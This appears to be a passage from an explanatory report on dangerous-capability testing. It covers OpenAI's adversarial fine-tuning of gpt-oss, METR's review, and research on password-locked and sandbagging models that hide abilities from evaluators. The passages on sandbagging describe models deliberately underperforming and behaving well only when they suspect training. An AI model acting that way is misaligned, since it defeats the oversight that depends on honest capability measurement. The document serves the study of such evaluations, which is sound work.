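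There are two plausible explanations for this. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through a lot of reinforcement learning before making the copies, so it expected targeted improvements rather than large ones. The specialist dataset was also fairly small and covered the necessary skills incompletely, so a larger one might have raised the score further. Wallace and colleagues list this limitation first among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

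Training hardly improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The released model never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The trained copy left its web browser unused 74 percent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and built a scaffold that let it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised the model's score by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more, but OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on their own computer. On somebody else's live system,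 hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

The cybersecurity copy's low scores are less reassuring because of how it failed. It misjudged time limits, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. METR had attributed most of o1's remaining failures to similar problems, which it considered fixable. OpenAI attributed its model's failures to a lack of general skill at long tasks, which more hacking practice would not be expected to fix. But an attacker could try to fix them with a better scaffold, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own scaffolds were simple.

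The results on the simulated networks are stronger evidence of a real limit, because no model broke into any of them without help. OpenAI's two accounts of the attempts with hints conflict. The company writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even then, while the paper implies that some attempts succeeded.

### The comparison with o3

To decide whether the copies had reached High, OpenAI compared them with o3, which it had rated below High that April. The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions about laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scores higher on the multiple-choice questions as well. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning.

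If the ability o3 showed in its tests was below High, and a fine-tuned gpt-oss shows no more ability than that, then the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High too. OpenAI had published no results for an o3 fine-tuned on biology, but this conclusion holds however well such a model might have done.

The argument depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3 being right, and by August there was more reason to doubt that assessment in biology. In July, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although one outside analysis found its test results similar to o3's. If a system at about that level needed strong safeguards, being slightly below o3 leaves little margin of safety for a model whose release OpenAI could never reverse.

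Some evidence suggests a larger gap. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. On SecureBio's automated tests, however, its average score was about the same as o3's.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked how much its release would add to what attackers could already download. It compared the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of the three scored close to the fine-tuned copy.

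OpenAI did not fine-tune the three competing models, and it ran most of their tests without web browsing. It therefore compared its own model at close to its best with less developed versions of the others, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored about 3 to 5 points lower on SecureBio's automated tests even with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art once they were available. Counting them is reasonable because an attacker could use them too, but the same test results would have made a weaker case for release a few weeks earlier.

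On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned copy did significantly better than the three competitors. OpenAI built this test from protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so models could not have memorised the answers.

If every developer uses this kind of comparison, open models could become dangerous without any single release looking like a large step. Ten releases that each improve on the last by 3 points add up to a 30-point gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. The comparison with o3 is therefore the more important of the two, because it addresses how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

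### METR's narrow assignment

OpenAI sent its plans to three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and had a one-hour Q&A with its authors.

METR published its account of the review in October 2025. OpenAI had asked METR for recommendations on eliciting dangerous capabilities or adding tests. The recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

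Fourteen business days, just under three weeks, is enough time to correct a faulty test or add a modest dataset, but probably not to have experts write thousands of new training examples or to run a laboratory trial with novices. The limit therefore left little time to fix the weakness that Wallace and colleagues put first, the small amount of specialist data.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI responded to those six as follows:

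- METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI fixed problems that had made models look better than they were and tested all the models again.
- METR wanted training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate mistakes.
- METR asked how scores changed when a model used more computing power during the test. OpenAI published charts, which showed little benefit.
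- METR asked what OpenAI assumed about the attacker's skills, data and computing power, and OpenAI described them in the paper.
- METR wanted failures due to refusals separated from failures due to inability. OpenAI added results for a helpful-only version.
- METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria.

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Across all 17 recommendations, METR counts eight as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine, evidently including the partly addressed one. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of its six on additional tests.

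The corrections to ProtocolQA also affect how to read OpenAI's earlier results. In its April system card, the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median expert's score of 42 percent, but in the August model card every model, including o3, scored below that. OpenAI had by then blocked some websites during the test, so looking up answers may explain part of o3's earlier score.

METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's score on it could determine whether the model was rated High. A correction that lowers scores on this test makes a High rating less likely, but this correction was right because METR agreed that the old version overestimated performance.

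The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of the urgent recommendations it rejected concerned attackers who use two models, asking a stronger closed model every question it will answer and using gpt-oss only for the rest. OpenAI declined to calculate a combined score because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which look harmless. That is a fair reason to skip the calculation, but it also means these tests can't measure how useful an open model without refusals would be for openly dangerous requests.

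### The missing criteria for High

METR asked about the criteria again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning criteria set before it saw the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore examine how OpenAI tried to raise the scores, but not check whether the resulting scores were low enough.

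OpenAI disclosed one indicative threshold, the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4 percent on TroubleshootingBench. It did not explain how many of its biology tests a model has to pass to count as High, or what happens if a model passes some and fails others.

Whether a model beats the experts depends on which expert score is used. On the multiple-choice questions about laboratory knowledge, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 percent, but none reached the expert group's consensus score of 80 percent. METR counted three tests on which o3 beat the experts, presumably using the lower figure. OpenAI also labels the expert score of 54 percent on ProtocolQA inconsistently, as the expert consensus in the model card and as the 80th percentile in the paper.

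OpenAI has a reasonable objection to a fixed formula. Under its framework, it judges a model's capabilities by weighing all the evidence, including how good the tests are, and a rigid pass mark could give too much weight to a bad test. Under METR's suggestion, a developer could still update its thresholds regularly, as long as it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

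METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft from its discussion of the criteria for High, because drafts are confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how the two versions differed, though METR thought the differences were worth mentioning and the point remained unresolved.

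### What a failed attempt is worth

OpenAI's failure to bring gpt-oss to High capability is good evidence that novices could not have done so in 2025. OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods and had people who knew the model well. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

The evidence is weaker for skilled attackers with more time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of advanced models' hacking abilities do not account for attackers' freedom to keep improving a system. Cyberattacks suit this kind of improvement because attackers can easily check whether an attempt worked and can make money when it does. OpenAI's tests measured what its team could do before the release, but attackers can keep working on the published weights for years, using better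 training methods and scaffolds as they appear.

OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, and an attacker might try to put it back. To estimate the effect, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. After similar training to remove refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology. This suggests that restoring the material would bring no quick gain, though Wallace and colleagues still list it as a way someone might make the model more capable.

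OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss is below the High capability threshold is most reliable for the techniques and data available in mid-2025. A developer can't withdraw published weights if a later test gives a worse result, which is a reason to ask for a wider margin below the threshold before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

### Repeating the exercise on closed models

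OpenAI had already tried the procedure on o4-mini, a model whose weights it had no plans to publish. The draft it gave the reviewers contained preliminary results for the maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and METR also received transcripts of that model's tests.

This is relevant to the dispute over Steven Adler's criticism. In April 2025, OpenAI placed o4-mini, a closed model, below High and reported no biology or cybersecurity scores for a task-specific copy. By that summer, it had made at least one such copy, probably as a rehearsal for gpt-oss. METR's account and the model card don't indicate whether the copy existed at the time of the April decision. OpenAI tested the copy, but neither the published paper nor the model card gives its scores on the dangerous capability tests.

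Repeating the exercise should also take less work than the first run, because OpenAI can reuse its training data, practice environments and method for removing refusals on a new model. It would still need experts to add harder problems as models improve, since a model learns little from questions it can already answer.

The comparison with o3 worked because gpt-oss was weaker than a model that OpenAI had already assessed. It would be harder to repeat with a company's most capable model, because the company has no stronger model below the threshold to compare it with. The company would have to compare the fine-tuned copy with the threshold itself, which requires the kind of clear criteria that METR asked for and did not get.

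A company also has to protect the fine-tuned copy it makes. Anyone with the right skills could train their own malicious gpt-oss once the weights were public, so OpenAI's copy added little danger. But a frontier model trained to be good at biological threats could be more dangerous than anything a thief could get elsewhere. The company would have to guard it closely and delete it after the tests.

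Outside testers have since evaluated less specialised versions of OpenAI's closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the launch candidate and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version of it. The tests include three of the four SecureBio used for gpt-oss.

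## Experiments on how much fine-tuning adds

Leaving out fine-tuning can change what a test finds, sometimes by a lot. In controlled experiments, training on a single correct solution often recovered an ability that researchers had hidden in a model, even where prompting failed. But these experiments used models well behind today's best, and they don't show how much fine-tuning would improve a current reasoning model's performance on a dangerous task.

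### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a model after its main training run. The original studies used different tests, and a gain of five points on a maths exam may mean more or less than five points on a coding test, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute the model would have needed to do equally well without the technique.

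Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 on a maths test means the technique raised the score as much as training the model with five times the compute would have.

One example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 computing operations. On tests of maths and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times as much training compute. The tools brought no significant gain on translation. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 operations, or less than 0.1% of the original training.

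| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, by prompting alone | Over 9 on many tests | None |
| Web browsing (WebGPT) | About 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% |
| Coding puzzles that the model wrote itself | Over 22 on coding | About 0.04% |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on maths and facts | About 0.1% |
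| Imitating a stronger model (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Cleaned scientific texts (Minerva) | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on science | About 10% |

Most of the fine-tuning would have fitted within the 1% cap in Anthropic's first policy. Toolformer could have used about 15 times as much fine-tuning and stayed under the cap. Minerva and Orca would have exceeded it, so a tester who stopped at 1% could have missed some of the largest gains in maths.

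These percentages don't include human labour. In one project in the review, the fine-tuning took only about 0.001% of the original compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. For a biology test, the equivalent work would need people with laboratory training.

The gains are also large compared with the buffers in the early frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A missed technique with a gain of 5 would use up most of that buffer in its field, and one with a gain of 20 would far exceed it.

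Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that individual figures are rough. They ran no experiments themselves, and the researchers whose results they used had reason to choose tests on which their own techniques did well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with newer models.

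The more serious problem is that the models in the review are old. Most of them had not learned to browse, use tools or reason step by step until someone applied the technique. Developers now build these skills into their products, so a tester who fine-tunes a current model starts with much of this gain. The review shows that a small amount of training after the main run can matter a great deal, but not how much is left to gain today.

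### Hiding an ability on purpose

When a fine-tuned model does better on a test, it is hard to tell whether the training taught it something new or brought out an ability it already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding a model's abilities. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured what the model could do by testing it with the password, then tried to reach the same score without it.

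They did this with models of about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The tasks were coding, maths, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code. They also trained very small models on a toy problem.

For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a model learns much less from a single-letter answer than from a full solution.

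The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's solutions, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it got. They pointed out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If those demonstrations were poor, a low score may have reflected the earlier model's limits.

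Reinforcement learning on the locked model's own answers recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes, without any worked solutions. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at maths that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

A password lock may be easier to undo than other causes of a model failing to show an ability. To check this, the researchers trained some of the toy models with the lock from the beginning instead of adding it later. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount.

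The experiment doesn't compare fine-tuning with good prompting, since the researchers made no special effort to build locks that would resist clever prompts. It also covers only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, so it provides little evidence of how much an attacker could teach a model with a large new dataset.

### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

A later experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic did compare the two methods, on larger models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The other team had to work out which two, without knowing how the first team had trained the models.

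The two models that hid their ability were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. When hiding it, they imitated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on hacking challenges.

The testers first did 160 hours of work without being allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity and tried many prompts, including worked examples, Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They judged only one of the five models correctly and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy.

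They then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test they tried, they took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. This exposed Cedar, but they ran out of time to train Oak the same way on hacking. The researchers did that after the game.

| Method | Cedar, which hid ability broadly | Oak, which hid only hacking ability |
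|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some honest models | 8 points on hacking |
| One solution to the same kind of task | Full recovery | About 35 points on hacking |
| One solution to a different kind of task | Large gains in most cases | Almost none |
| Training not to refuse | None | None |

The last row matters for the companies' tests because a helpful-only model is the standard research version in OpenAI's system cards. Training the models not to refuse brought refusals close to zero, but it did not improve any model's performance and lowered most scores considerably. If a model gives poor answers without refusing, a helpful-only version may do no better.

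Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training against refusals did recover hidden abilities, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues. They note that these studies often used training data much closer to the test questions. If this explains the better results, a developer would need to match its anti-refusal training to each danger, which would make it more like task-specific fine-tuning.

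Training raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while giving Oak its password raised it by only 13, so the gain was much larger than the ability the researchers had hidden could explain. The training probably also fixed ordinary weaknesses, such as clumsy use of tools. The researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which may have inflated the gain slightly.

Models that weren't deliberately underperforming sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on difficult science questions. These gains made it harder for the testers to identify the models that were, and by the end the testers still judged only two of the five correctly. Such gains are much less of a problem in a dangerous capability test, because the developer needs to know what the model can do whether or not it was deliberately underperforming.

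Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Several models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, but their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so they only had to repeat the winning game.

### Harder locks in 2026

Two papers from late 2026 suggest treating these recoveries with caution. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a hidden ability is trivial to recover, recovering it shows only that it was poorly hidden. The paper describes test models built in stages, including one to make them resist prompting and a later one to make them resist further training. A method that works on password-locked models may therefore fail on a model that hides its abilities better.

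Testers also have options that require fewer resources than training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. This partly recovered the hidden ability without any training or worked solutions. They then compared the model's states with the ability hidden and partly recovered to look for the parts of the network involved in hiding it.

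With either approach, a company testing a new model still can't tell how much capability it has missed. The researchers in these experiments can tell whether they have recovered everything because they know what they hid. But if fine-tuning raises a new model's score by 10 points, the company can't tell whether another method would have raised it by 30.

### Whether broad training already does the work

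The best argument against task-specific fine-tuning is that developers already do something similar on a much larger scale. Current reasoning models go through a lot of reinforcement learning on coding, maths and science before anyone tests them for dangerous capabilities, so a few thousand more examples may add little.

OpenAI's exercise with gpt-oss, a reasoning model, supports this, especially in cybersecurity, where targeted training hardly improved the scores. But it is only one exercise by one company.

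The argument is also more convincing for some skills than for others, because reinforcement learning needs a way to judge answers. A computer can check whether a program runs or a hacking attempt worked, but it can't easily check whether advice on growing a virus would succeed in a laboratory. So broad training has probably brought out more of a model's skill at hacking than at practical biology.

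Broad training also may not stop a model from deliberately hiding its abilities. Taylor and colleagues describe how a model could perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and badly elsewhere. It could also avoid good answers so consistently during reinforcement learning that there are none to reward. The locked models in 2024 similarly produced too few correct maths answers to learn from.

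This matters more if current models are likely to hide abilities. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to hide them. They think today's models probably couldn't do so undetected without such training, but they give no strong assurance of this. For now, ordinary under-elicitation is probably the more common reason for a score that is too low.

### When fine-tuning lowers the score

A badly trained copy can do worse than the original, as most of the models trained not to refuse did in the auditing game. Reasoning models may be especially easy to damage. They often develop their own way of working through a problem, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training them on another model's solutions could disrupt it. The 2024 experiments also showed the benefit of examples that suit the model. Training on reference answers left the model well short of its hidden ability to find mistakes in code,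 while training on answers from its own unlocked version recovered nearly all of that ability.

This is a reason to fine-tune carefully, but it hardly justifies leaving fine-tuning out. Testers can run both the original model and the fine-tuned copy and use the higher score. A failed attempt then takes time and money but doesn't make the model look safer, as long as the developer doesn't present the failure as proof that the model can't do better.

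Testers who train many copies of a model and report the best one risk picking a lucky result. They can avoid this by choosing the copy by its results on practice tasks and saving the real test for the end. METR (2024) separates the two this way in its example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems.

### Scarce and dangerous examples

Good examples of dangerous work are scarce and hazardous to collect, but testers may need very few if a model already has an ability and fails to show it. In the auditing game, testers could use at most sixteen examples per test, a limit meant to imitate having to write each one by hand, and they relied on just one.

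Teaching a model a new ability takes more training than drawing out one it already has. The 2024 study does not cover teaching new abilities, and it warns that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the training examples. Developers face this problem at the highest thresholds, where they have to rule out that a model could do the work of a world-leading specialist.

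A company could avoid the danger by training on harmless tasks that need similar skills. The two main experiments seem to disagree about whether this works. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on examples from one field often unlocked abilities in others, even when each field had its own password. But Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on general reasoning problems.

The results seem to depend on whether the model was also holding back on the training tasks. In 2024, the training examples usually came from fields in which the researchers had hidden the model's ability. Training was much less effective when the examples came from a new field in which they had not hidden it. Oak was not holding back on general reasoning, so training it on correct solutions would have done little to change its behavior on hacking tasks.

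A model that holds back only on dangerous questions might show its full skill on harmless ones and gain nothing from training on them. Testers can still use harmless data to find out whether a model learns quickly in a field, but they may need at least one good example of the dangerous task to recover an ability the model hides selectively.

### No agreed recipe

Nobody has settled how many examples to use, how long to train, or whether to use worked solutions or reinforcement learning, and no single answer fits the experiments. One example was often enough for coding and several hundred for multiple-choice questions, but for some tasks no amount of poor data was enough. A company that promised a fixed training procedure might follow it and still get a weak result.

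Developers use prompting in every test, though, and it has the same problem. In the auditing game, different models responded to different prompts, and some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of honest models. The testers never found a reliable way to interpret these gains.

METR suggests judging the result rather than the method. Under its protocol, testers keep improving the fine-tuning, prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, then ask whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the real test. If so, they haven't finished. METR designed the evaluation for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Repeating it for every model is a lot of work, but a company that spends far more on training can afford it.

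Outsiders can apply the same standard only if they can train the model. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* asks companies to give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model, and lists access to good fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a bonus. In the auditing game, the testers caught Cedar only after they got this kind of access.

### Adding a margin to the score

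Testers can also add a margin to the measured score to account for capabilities they failed to elicit. In METR's protocol, they measure the model's performance, then adjust the result for further training or a given number of months of elicitation before comparing it with the threshold.

METR sorts its tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers tasks of about 4 to 15 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long as the level before. Testers add up the model's average success rates at all the levels to get a total, L, and convert it into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours.

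One of METR's hypothetical models succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If the developer expects better elicitation to add half a level, the horizon doubles to about 3.4 hours, which would put the model past a 3-hour threshold.

A margin needs no dangerous training data and takes little time. Unlike a fine-tuned copy, it can also allow for scaffolds and techniques that nobody has invented yet. A wide enough margin can be safer than a mediocre attempt at fine-tuning.

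It is difficult to choose the size of the margin. To help with this, METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, measuring among other things how much OpenAI's later training had improved them. METR called the results rough estimates, and they concern moderately easy tasks and models that are now old. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also notes that its tasks measure general engineering and research ability and are not closely tied to particular threats. A margin based on these results may be quite wrong for biology.

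Forecasting the gains has not advanced much further. Eli and Joel tried to build on the 2023 review in *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but described their work as incomplete and full of guesswork.

Hidden abilities are even harder to cover with a margin, because the gap between scores before and after training can vary so much. In the auditing game, training on one example added about 35 points to Oak's hacking score but 7 points to its score on a set of reasoning problems. A 10-point margin would have been enough for the reasoning problems but far too small for hacking. A 35-point margin on every test would have put many harmless models over a threshold.

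METR therefore asks for fine-tuning as well as the margin in its protocol, and its guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work. A developer that skips fine-tuning needs a larger margin and has less evidence about how large it should be.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need less of either if it watches how people use its model and can step in when someone finds a dangerous improvement. This is reasonable while the model runs only on the developer's machines, but it stops working once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.
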